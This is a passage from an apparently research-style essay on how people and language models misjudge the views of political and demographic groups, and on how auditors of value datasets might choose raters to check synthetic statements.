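The largest error, in the top left, is that liberals thought conservatives cared far less about harm and fairness than they really did. In a dataset, this error would show up as missing arguments. To take two invented examples, a liberal asked to write a conservative case against welfare payments might produce "People should respect the rules and work for a living," while a conservative might say, "Welfare traps families in poverty, and it's unfair to neighbours who work long hours for the same money." The liberal's version omits the appeals to harm and fairness that a liberal reader would find easiest to understand, even though it isn't especially extreme.

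People can also misjudge their opponents' motives. Chambers and Melnyk, whose work Graham and colleagues discuss, studied opposed groups such as hawks and doves or the two sides on abortion. Members of each group tended to think their adversaries were driven by opposition to the group's core values, when the adversaries were promoting values of their own. A supporter of abortion rights who makes this mistake might write the other side's view as "Women should not control their own bodies", while an opponent of abortion would be more likely to say "An unborn child has a right to life." Both invented sentences support the same policy, so checking which position they take, or how extreme it is, would not distinguish them. A statement that only negates the other side's value and offers none of its own is a warning sign of this error.

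Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) argue that in the debate over affirmative action, people see their own experiences as a source of insight and their adversaries' experiences as a source of bias. People therefore expect the other side to be relatively extreme and ideologically consistent. A writer who expects this would leave out the doubts and exceptions that real people attach to their opinions.

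Even people who hold a view can misjudge what others on their side think. In Graham and colleagues' results, conservatives also underestimated how much conservatives care about harm and fairness, and liberals were the least accurate about liberals. People apparently hold stereotypes of their own side, which may be one reason why hawks rejected more than a quarter of the statements that other hawks had written for "the typical hawk" rather than for themselves. An auditor therefore needs to check the instructions in a dataset's documentation even when the writers held the views they wrote. To get a person's own view, the instructions can ask "What do you think about welfare, and why?" instead of "What do conservatives think about welfare?", which invites a stereotype.

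The sample contained 1,174 liberals and only 500 conservatives, and the median age of all participants was 28. The conservatives may have known more liberals than most conservatives do, which could help explain why they guessed more accurately. Graham and colleagues also compared the guesses with answers from a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people and again found exaggeration. But all the guesses came from the website's visitors, so the evidence that people exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that liberals exaggerate most.

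### Picturing the wrong people

Writers may also start with a mistaken picture of who is on the other side. For *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) surveyed 1,000 Americans in March 2015, asking them what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people commonly associate with that party. On average, respondents thought 38.2% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2%. They thought 31.7% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, compared with a true figure of 6.3%.

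Across all eight groups, respondents overestimated the true share by an average of 342%. The high earners raise that average considerably, because their true share is so small that even a small error is a large percentage of it. The average for the other seven groups is about 157%. Some errors were modest. For example, respondents estimated that 40.4% of Republicans live in the South, when the true figure was 35.7%.

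People also misjudged their own party, though less badly. Democrats overestimated the Democratic groups by 214%, and Republicans overestimated them by 306%. Republicans overestimated the Republican groups by about 381%, and Democrats overestimated them by about 515%.

Ahler and Sood explain these errors with a theory of stereotypes. A characteristic *c* becomes stereotypical of a group *g* when the ratio Pr(*c* | *g*) / Pr(*c* | not *g*) is high, meaning it is more common inside the group than outside it. It can still be rare within the group. Few Republicans are rich, but if rich people are more common among Republicans than among others, wealth helps distinguish the party and comes to mind easily. The sorting check on TwinViews favours distinctive statements in the same way.

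People infer opinions from group membership, so a wrong picture of who belongs to a group can distort the views they write for it. Someone who pictures Republicans as rich will probably give a rich person's reasons for cutting taxes. In a separate survey of Californians, respondents estimated how many Republicans held conservative positions, and those with the most distorted picture of the party's makeup gave estimates 13 percentage points higher than those with the least distorted picture. That is only a correlation, but Ahler and Sood also ran experiments, in which participants who were told the true shares came to see the other party's supporters as less extreme.

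Other surveys have measured guesses about opinions directly. Levendusky and Malhotra, whose research The Pennsylvania Gazette describes, compared voters' own positions on issues such as immigration and the capital gains tax with the positions they attributed to "typical" Democrats and Republicans. Voters overestimated how divided the parties' supporters were. More in Common, a non-profit that studies political division, asked people what share of the other side held particular views and compared the guesses with that side's own answers. The guesses were typically about double the real figures, according to a summary by Heterodox Academy, which promotes diversity of opinion in universities.

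Such an error would lead a dataset writer to produce weak men. If 30% of a party's supporters hold a harsh view and the writer believes 60% do, the writer may present it as the party's typical position. Approval from people who hold the view would not reveal the error, as with any weak man.

More in Common found larger errors among the most partisan people and among heavier users of most kinds of media. The errors also seemed larger among more educated people, especially in what liberals with college degrees believed about Republicans. Ahler and Sood also found that, for seven of their eight groups, the people who followed politics most closely had the most distorted estimates. These are correlations, so political interest and education may not cause the errors. But together with Yeomans's result, they give no reason to expect knowledgeable writers to describe their opponents well.

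### Two objections to the surveys

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a post by a psychologist and two collaborators, suggests that respondents in this research may be expressing dislike rather than their actual beliefs about the other side. A Democrat who attributes an outrageous opinion to most Republicans may just mean "I don't like Republicans." If so, the same person might write a fair statement of Republican views when given a reason to try.

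To test whether dislike was distorting people's answers, Ahler and Sood paid some of them for accuracy. In an online experiment, all participants earned 25 cents for completing the survey, and one group could earn five cents more for each of eight estimates that fell within five percentage points of the truth. The bonus made no statistically significant difference to any of the eight average estimates. For example, the group offered the bonus estimated that 34.9% of Republicans earned over $250,000, compared with 31.5% in the other group. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the typical estimate was wrong by about 23 points. Dislike that a few cents can overcome cannot explain much of that error. A larger reward might have had more effect.

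They tested two other explanations in the same way. Some people are bad at percentages, and their estimates for all the groups in a population often add up to more than 100%. Forcing the estimates to add up to 100% reduced the average error by only about two points. Others may not know how common a group is in the country, but showing participants the national figures did not make them more accurate.

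These experiments tested beliefs about who belongs to each party, so they don't directly show that guesses about opinions or values are sincere. For values, the best evidence of sincerity is that people in Graham and colleagues' study exaggerated in the same direction about their own side. Conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm, which dislike of conservatives would not explain. For written arguments, the evidence is that Yeomans's participants had trouble imitating the other side even though they had an incentive to do it well.

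The other doubt, that researchers may choose questions likely to reveal large errors, is harder to answer. Experimental History points out that nobody can draw a random sample of all possible questions, and that a researcher with the opposite bias could probably publish as many papers about accurate perceptions. Ahler and Sood chose groups because people associate them with a party, and they acknowledge that their list is not systematic. They also found that people underestimated groups that don't fit the stereotype, such as Republicans earning under $50,000. But those answers came from the participants whose estimates had to add up to 100, so anyone who overestimated the rich had to underestimate another group.

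The choice of subject can also bias the results. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tests language models against three surveys of American partisans. The surveys cover how moral and intelligent each party's supporters are, whether they would undermine democracy to win, and how they regard the other side. All three subjects involve hostility or threat, and people may misjudge their opponents less on school funding or road repairs. This objection applies less to Graham and colleagues because they used a complete questionnaire and reported every scale, although earlier research had already shown that liberals and conservatives answer it differently.

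Readers therefore can't treat a figure such as "about double" as the average error across all opinions. But this objection matters less to an auditor than to a political scientist, because dataset builders, including IBM's, also choose divisive topics. If people misjudge each other mainly on these topics, an auditor would need to check a dataset's writers on them.

A wrong estimate also doesn't necessarily lead to a bad statement. Someone can overestimate how many Republicans oppose all immigration and still write a convincing paragraph as a Republican. Many people passed as their opponents in experiments by Experimental History and in *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025). Experimental History suggests that Yeomans's participants may have done worse because of the issue, or because they only listed arguments instead of writing a whole statement. An auditor can use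 surveys of misperception to decide where to look for errors, but not to estimate the error rate in written statements.

### Whether researchers do better

The people in these studies were mostly students, website visitors and online workers. Researchers who build datasets might do better, since they have time to look up polls, read what the other side has published and revise their drafts, and they expect others to examine their work. They also tend to be highly educated, and those who work on political datasets are probably interested in politics, but neither characteristic was associated with greater accuracy in the surveys.

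*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which shows how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP) know their colleagues' opinions. The field produces language models and many of the datasets used to test them. In May and June 2022, 480 people gave their opinions on disputed questions in the field and predicted how others would answer.

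Respondents' predictions of their colleagues' views were sometimes far off. One question was whether larger versions of existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had expected about 47% to agree. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, and underestimated how many thought linguistic structure and work with other disciplines were important.

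The respondents were describing their own profession, and they read each other's papers and attended the same conferences. The most likely explanation is that enthusiasts for scaling were more visible than everyone else, although the survey could not test this. If a visible minority can mislead researchers about their own colleagues, it can presumably also mislead them about evangelical Christians or trade unionists, whom they may know mainly through the news.

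The Metasurvey also has weaknesses as evidence. Respondents chose to take part, so if enthusiasts for scaling were less likely to answer, the predictions could have been closer to the field's actual views than to the sample's. The organisers deliberately asked about controversies, so the same objection about question choice applies. Respondents also predicted how common an opinion was but did not have to write it out. A researcher who thinks half the field believes in scaling may still be able to explain accurately why somebody would.

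No published study appears to have asked people who write value datasets to state views they reject, then had people who hold those views judge the statements against a baseline. It is unknown whether dataset writers' expertise makes them better at this than the students in the 1972 study.

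## Errors to expect when a language model writes the views

Language models now write many of the statements in value datasets, including all of those in TwinViews-13k. A prompt usually identifies the people whose view the model should state by a label, such as "conservative" or "blind person", but the text that contains the label is often by somebody else. This may weaken the advantage a model could have over a human outsider from learning from far more text than any crowd worker could read, including some by people who hold the views.

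### What a model learns from a group's name

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, give two reasons why a model that speaks for a group might misrepresent it. The first is that writers rarely state their identity. A blind man who reviews a restaurant has no reason to mention that he is blind, so his opinions aren't linked to the words "blind person". Those words may just as easily come from a sighted journalist or a relative. A model that learns which words occur together will then associate the label with what other people say about the group.

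The second reason is the training objective, which penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards the more likely answer and so erases differences among a group's members.

This second argument needs a qualification, because the penalty alone favours keeping the minority answer. Suppose 70% of a group would answer "yes" to a question and 30% "no". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.39. The missing link between texts and writers is a greater threat to the minority answer, since a model can't learn how opinion divides within a group if it can't tell which texts the group wrote.

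Later training on human preferences may also make a model's outputs less varied. Suchecki and Florès (2026) cite evidence of this effect in *Answering the persona, not the person*, but they do not claim that it caused the lack of variety in the models they tested.

### Members, outsiders and four models from 2023

Wang and colleagues tested their argument on 16 American identities: three races, three genders, three generations, four combinations of race and gender, and three groups defined by disability or its absence. They recruited 3,200 participants. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The researchers then told four models (Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) to "speak from the perspective of" a person with that identity, and collected 100 answers to each question.

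One question was what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Others covered political topics such as immigration and health care, and each group received the two topics on which its members' survey answers differed most from other people's. In the last type, annotation tasks, participants judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote a gloomy message in positive terms.

The main measure used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. For each of the 100 model answers, the researchers found the nearest answer by a group member and the nearest by an outsider. They averaged each distance and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. If the outsiders' answers were closer, the model sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The researchers first removed phrases such as "as a woman",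 which would have made the comparison trivial.

They repeated this with five other measures, including word overlap and the participants' positions on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America, and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to outsiders, for the five identities that Wang and colleagues single out.

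| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | Not singled out | 27 |
| Woman | Not singled out | 26 |

The experiment found no such consistent pattern for the other 11 identities, so it does not show that models always sound like outsiders. The comparisons also overlap because all six measures describe the same answers.

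Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more than members do. White Americans seldom mention being white, though other people may, and outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked about immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes views on immigration this way, but a blind person would be more likely to talk about jobs, law or family.

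The annotation tasks showed no such effect, apparently because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) reports a similar pattern in human data. Across ten sets of human judgments on matters such as toxicity and politeness, the annotators' recorded characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation. For votes in the 2012 presidential election, characteristics that included political attitudes explained about 72%. A model therefore has much more room to misrepresent group differences when it writes political statements than when it labels messages for rudeness.

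Two weaknesses in the human data make the counts less reliable. Members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly, and in those cases it means little that a model's answers are closer to one group's than the other's. Some participants also seem to have used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers read a selection of answers about life in America and judged that eight outsiders answering as women had done so, but none of the women. For non-binary people, the estimate was six outsiders and two members. Even a few machine-written texts among the outsiders' answers could be the closest match for many of a model's answers in a nearest-neighbour comparison, so the results for these groups may be too high. Among men and Millennials, more members than outsiders appeared to have used a model, which would make the results for those groups too low.

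#### Names in place of labels

If labels lead models to write what outsiders say about a group, then a cue that members attach to their own writing, such as a name, should help. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four groups. This usually brought the models' answers as Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups had written, although a gap remained. Llama-2's answers as Black men were an exception. Names made less difference for White men and women.

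This supports the explanation, but the remedy can only help with identities that a name can suggest, such as race and gender. Names don't indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, and those were among the groups that the models represented worst. A name may also carry stereotypes of its own.

#### Too few different answers

All four models also gave less varied answers than real members on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the scale's five points. Models answering as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

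Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve this. GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4, and even then its answers were less varied in meaning than people's. Wang and colleagues found that a builder who only wants a wide range of responses doesn't need demographic labels. Short invented biographies, with details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal, usually produced at least as much variety.

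### When the persona displaces the topic

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) test whether a model answering as a persona produces a caricature, which they define by two conditions. The first is individuation, meaning that a classifier can distinguish the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". The second is exaggeration, which they measure on a scale from 0, where an answer resembles what the model writes about the topic with no persona, to 1, where it resembles what the model writes as the persona with no topic.

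In one study, GPT-4 wrote forum posts and interview answers as 15 kinds of people. When the topic was computers and electronics, the posts written as an unspecified person discussed computers and electronics, while those written as a non-binary person were about identity. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and lower for more specific ones. A prompt for "a conservative statement about health" therefore combines two of the conditions that produced the most exaggeration, and a question about a particular health policy would be safer.

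Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers only with its other answers, so their scores do not measure how much they differed from real people's answers. A persona with a low score can still be stereotyped. The "woman" persona had low scores, but when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, one post praised a new vacuum cleaner.

The models in both experiments are long out of date. Wang and colleagues predicted that the defects would persist as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text, and later tests give this some support. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five later models. Self-descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas contained more words that distinguished their group from others, and varied less in meaning. Up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial and ethnic groups.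 These tests did not repeat the comparison between members and outsiders. Most of the evidence on newer models instead compares their survey answers with real people's.

### When group membership explains too much

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. The respondents came from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and from 63 countries in the World Values Survey. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

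Their central measure is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, which statisticians call eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer, and 1 if everyone within each group gives the same answer but the groups differ. Suppose four liberals and four conservatives rate from 1 to 4 how strongly they disagree that men should earn the money and women should look after the home. The liberals answer 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the conservatives answer 3, 2, 2 and 1. The group averages are 3 and 2, and the overall average is 2.5.

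The variation between groups is the squared distance from each person's group average to the overall average, summed over the eight people, which gives 8 × 0.5² = 2. The variation within groups is the squared distance from each person's answer to their group's average, summed the same way, which gives 2 for the liberals and 2 for the conservatives, or 4 in total. Politics therefore explains 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%, of the variation. If a model answered 3 for every liberal and 2 for every conservative, both averages would be right, but politics would explain 100% of the variation.

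Language models can make a person's group predict their opinions more strongly than it does among real people, an error called *over-determination*. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers to a survey question about gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. On a question about confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among Americans and up to 67% in the models.

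These are extreme cases. Across all combinations of question and group, the median excess was between about 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model, the survey and the prompt (excluding one condition in which most of the output was unusable). Sample size may explain part of this excess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated the human share from the full surveys, but the models answered for only about 100 people per question. Dividing 100 people into seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variation on average even if politics had no effect on their answers. This could account for much of a small excess, but not for a rise from 10% to more than 60%.

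The larger models did no better. The median excess was 10.4 points for Sonnet and 5.9 for the smaller Haiku when the researchers asked for a probability for each answer to the American questions. It was 13.6 points for the larger Llama and 3.0 for the smaller one when they asked for single answers to the World Values Survey.

In some cases, over-determination made a small difference between groups look large. The World Values Survey asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, but Sonnet's answers for the same groups differed by 74 points. A dataset builder who asked Sonnet for one statement by graduates and another by people who left school early could get two opposing views on a question where the groups largely agree.

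The models also predicted individuals' answers no better than a lookup table that Chen, Zhu and Zheng built for comparison. The table returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details. It predicted 58.9% of the American answers correctly, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table scored about 39%, while the models scored between 17% and 28%.

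Suchecki and Florès found over-determination using a large sample. They created 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one real person in the European Social Survey, and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. The details used to describe each person explained 19% of the variation in people's answers. Those details accounted for more variation in the synthetic answers, equal to 47% of the total human variation for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as among people.

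They attribute this to the model giving the typical answer for a description. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who fitted the same description, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answers. Variation between runs of the same prompt was only 12% of the variation among real people that the description could not explain. Ten statements from one prompt are therefore a poor substitute for statements from ten people who hold the view.

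### Opinions that fit together too neatly

A group label can also make a synthetic respondent's opinions too consistent with one another. Political scientists have long argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that fit an ideology. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested whether synthetic respondents show the same pattern by giving three recent models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of people in three American surveys.

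The synthetic public was tidier in three ways:

- Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people.
- The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide.
- The spread of opinion within each party was 41% to 91% of the real spread.

Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only closed commercial model of the three, had the most extreme result on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, so its results are not exactly comparable with the other models'.

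A real Republican might oppose higher taxes and also want strict rules for banks. If a model writes all the Republican statements in a dataset, the dataset may leave out people with mixed views like these, even though many Republicans accept each statement on its own. Someone who checks the statements one at a time won't notice the omission.

### What synthetic respondents do well

Some researchers are much more favourable to synthetic respondents, and they have good evidence for populations as a whole. In the best-known early work, as Suchecki and Florès summarise it, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave models the characteristics of American survey respondents and reproduced patterns of attitudes in the real data. Suchecki and Florès also describe a 2025 study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The researchers had a model write free answers rather than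 give numbers, then matched each answer to points on a scale. The resulting scores ranked the products about 90% as reliably as a repeat survey of people would.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's own results are favourable for the overall spread of answers, which they compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. On the American questions, all four models scored between 0.011 and 0.023 when asked for probabilities, and between 0.056 and 0.090 when asked for single answers. It therefore helps to ask a model how opinion divides instead of having it play one person at a time.

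*A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which GPT-4o first inferred a synthetic voter's ideology and then chose a candidate, using information about the parties' policies. For the 2024 presidential election, which took place after the model's training data ended, the simulated state vote shares were off by an average of about 3.5 percentage points. Simpler prompts produced errors of more than 20 points.

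The results for groups within those totals were less realistic. In the 2020 election, men preferred the Republican candidate by about 2 points, but Yu and colleagues' simulated men preferred him by 47.6 points. Ideology also predicted the simulated votes much better than it predicts real ones.

A language model's simulation can get the overall total right while getting each group wrong, because the errors can cancel out. In an invented example with equal numbers of men and women, 51% of men and 45% of women vote Republican, which makes 48% overall. A simulation in which 74% of men and 22% of women vote Republican also gives 48%. An accurate total can show how common a view is, and it could help a dataset builder decide which positions to include, but it doesn't show that a statement labelled "what men think" represents men.

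### Flattening and exaggeration

Critics of synthetic respondents complain both that models flatten groups and that models exaggerate them. These complaints are mostly compatible, because flattening reduces differences within a group, while exaggeration increases differences between groups. A model that makes all conservatives alike and all liberals alike has flattened both groups, and it may also have moved them further apart.

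A high share of explained variation can come from either error. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by *d*, with a standard deviation *s* within each, the share is η² = (*d*²/4) / (*d*²/4 + *s*²). The table uses invented figures.

| | Gap between groups | Standard deviation within groups | Variation that the group explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Model that doubles the gap | 1.2 | 0.9 | 31% |
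| Model that halves the variety | 0.6 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Model that does both | 1.2 | 0.45 | 64% |

The last row is close to the result for gender roles. The two middle rows have the same η² although only one of the models exaggerates the difference between the groups, so an auditor can't tell from η² alone which error occurred. The repairs would differ, because the first model needs more moderate statements and the second needs a wider range of statements.

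Studies that measured variety within groups mostly found too little of it in the models' answers. Bang and colleagues found this within parties, and Wang and colleagues found it under nearly every identity label. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the label altered the models' answers more than real differences between people would justify.

The evidence on gaps between groups is less consistent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that Sonnet's gaps were typically 2.3 to 2.5 times the real ones, and Bang and colleagues also found gaps that were too wide. But Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found gaps that were too narrow. They gave 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) up to 15 demographic details about each respondent and eight of the person's real answers to other questions. With all 15 details, the typical gap between groups was about a fifth of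 its real size.

These models reproduced 76% of the real group differences in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but only 22% of those in their attitudes, such as their views on the government's responsibilities. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think the federal government should not treat economic inequality as a priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

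Models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven models represented atheists as more likely to say so. A model that wrote statements on this question could assign each group the other's view.

Wang, Shan and Ku also tested whether the models relied on a person's earlier answers or on their demographic labels. They swapped the demographic details among respondents but kept each person's earlier answers the same. In the survey, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments such as stocks outside a retirement account. After the swap, the typical model's answers differed by 51 points between people labelled with these incomes, but by only 2 points between people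 who actually had them. The models still relied on the labels, even where most of the differences they produced were too small.

Prompt wording may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences between countries in models' answers as a percentage of the differences among real people. When the prompt gave only a person's country, four models produced differences of 184% to 501% of the real ones. When it added a long list of personal traits and beliefs, the same models produced 14% to 59%. If the prompt includes only that someone is Indian, the model has just that label to use, while a longer description gives it other cues.

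The added traits came from the same fixed list for every country, so a synthetic Indian and a synthetic German were equally likely to have any given trait. This would reduce national differences whatever the model did. Chae and colleagues also found that these detailed prompts mostly scored better on the usual measures of accuracy, even though they reduced the differences between countries the most. Someone who chose a prompt by its accuracy score could therefore end up with the least distinct groups.

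The topic probably matters too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's most extreme results concerned political views, which have a clear stereotype on the internet. Wang, Shan and Ku's largest errors concerned religion and ethnic origin. No experiment has varied the prompt, the topic and the type of group together, so an auditor can't predict the direction of the error for a new dataset and has to check for errors in both directions.

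Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice answers. A model that chooses the wrong option for a group will probably also misstate the group's view in writing. Even when it chooses the right option, it may give reasons that no member would give. Only Wang and colleagues compared free text by models with free text by members of the groups, and they did not ask members whether they accepted the models' text.

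### Adding variety without adding noise

A dataset builder who finds the statements too uniform may raise the temperature or tell the model to avoid stereotypes. Bang and colleagues found that such changes mostly made the answers more random. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides in 8.1% of cases. With one of the open models, personas generated with these changes switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases between two runs. This inconsistency is part of the reason their opinions on different issues looked less tightly linked.

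Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting peculiarities: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, such as tradition and personal success, and a position on each issue relative to the rest of its party. A persona might be a strong Democrat who is "somewhat more conservative" than most Democrats on climate policy. These departures are more common among personas with little interest in politics, as they are among real people. The researchers then adjust the answers to match published totals for each party.

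With the same open model, these personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases. The researchers also measured the error in the links between issues. This error was 1.10 between two samples of real people, 1.65 for the new personas, whose consistency was nearly human, and 2.15 for the best of the other methods. With GPT-6.1-Sol, however, simply telling the model that real people often hold mixed views gave a smaller error than the new personas did (1.91 against 2.22) after the researchers adjusted the answers to match each party's totals.

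Random departures from the party's position make a synthetic population more realistic as a whole, but they aren't based on any real person's answers. If a dataset contained a statement by a Democrat who is more conservative than the party on climate policy, the model would have to invent that person's reasons. The statement would be a hollow man unless some real Democrats hold that view for those reasons.

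## Choosing the people who judge the statements

To test whether a statement represents a view, an auditor has to ask people who hold that view, and so needs a rule for deciding who they are. The choice of rule can reverse the verdict on the statement. For a statement in favour of the death penalty, the auditor could select raters by party (Republicans), demographic group (people over 60), stated position (people who say they favour the death penalty) or strength of commitment (people who say they favour it strongly).

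### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose a dataset has two statements in favour of the death penalty. The moderate one is "The death penalty should be available for the worst murders when the evidence is very strong." The harsh one is "Murderers deserve to die, and the courts should stop hearing their endless appeals." Suppose also that 50% of firm supporters, 90% of mild supporters and 10% of opponents accept the moderate statement, and that 90%, 40% and 0% of these groups accept the harsh one. The table shows the results for four panels of 100 raters.

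| Panel | Firm supporters | Mild supporters | Opponents | Accept the moderate statement | Accept the harsh statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 48% |
| People over 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 34% |
| Supporters of the death penalty | 40 | 60 | 0 | 74% | 60% |
| Firm supporters only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |

Both statements do poorly with the Republican panel. But of the 50 Republicans who reject the moderate statement, 27 oppose the death penalty, so their answers can't be used to judge whether the wording suits people who support it. The panel of people over 60 has the same problem.

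The last two panels contain only people who hold the view, yet they disagree about which statement is better. A dataset builder who consulted only firm supporters would keep the harsh statement and drop the moderate one, although supporters as a whole accept the moderate one more often. Firm supporters are the right judges of a statement labelled as the view of firm supporters, but if the label is "what supporters of the death penalty think", the panel needs firm and mild supporters in roughly their real proportions.

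### Grouping people by their position on the issue

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people on opposite sides of an issue could approve of the same AI-written answer. To define the sides, they divided 7,434 Americans by their positions on each issue instead of by party or ideology, mainly because a single liberal–conservative division doesn't fit every controversy. Each participant stated a position on four of 20 issues, and most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Opinions on the death penalty and labour unions followed the liberal–conservative division especially loosely. Grouping by issue also works in countries where politics doesn't divide along American lines.

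Party is still useful for finding people likely to hold a view. In the same data, people who took the conservative side on one issue were somewhat more likely to take it on others. An auditor looking for people with a conservative view can therefore advertise to Republicans first, but should decide who qualifies by asking them about the issue.

The wording of that question matters. Stray and colleagues searched past polls for a standard question on each issue. For gun control, they compared three wordings and preferred one that contrasts the right to own guns with controlling gun ownership. Pollsters had used it in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024. An auditor who borrows an established question can also compare the panel with national polls.

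The screening question has to be as specific as the statement, and a two-sided question may be too coarse for some statements. On abortion, participants chose between "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". The second answer covers both people who would ban every abortion and people who would allow it after rape. If half of this group rejected the statement "Abortion is wrong whatever the circumstances", an auditor couldn't tell whether the statement was a straw man or a fair account of the stricter position.

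Many datasets, such as TwinViews, label statements by ideology or party. Labeling a statement "conservative" implies that conservatives commonly hold the position and that the wording suits those who do. An auditor can test the first by asking a broad sample of conservatives for their position, and the second by asking those who hold the position whether the wording suits them. A single approval figure would mix the two, as ValuePrism's second check did.

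How strongly people hold a view can affect their judgments as well as their positions. Stray and colleagues cite research on the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. That research concerns coverage of both sides, so it may not apply to a statement of the rater's own view. It is still a reason to ask raters how strongly they hold their position and to report results for firm and mild holders separately.

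### How well people predict what offends others

Finding people who hold a view takes time and money, so a dataset builder may instead ask whoever is available to judge the statements on their behalf. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested a similar substitution in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents how offensive they found online comments, and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find them. They called the second judgment *vicarious offence*.

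The researchers chose 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 came from general political discussion, 600 contained the word "abortion" and 600 contained the word "gun". For the general set, they chose a mix of comments that nearly all of nine automatic classifiers flagged as offensive, comments that almost none flagged, and comments on which the classifiers disagreed. The final pool of raters had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. Twenty people rated each comment, including at least six from each political group.

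One comment was that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents did not.

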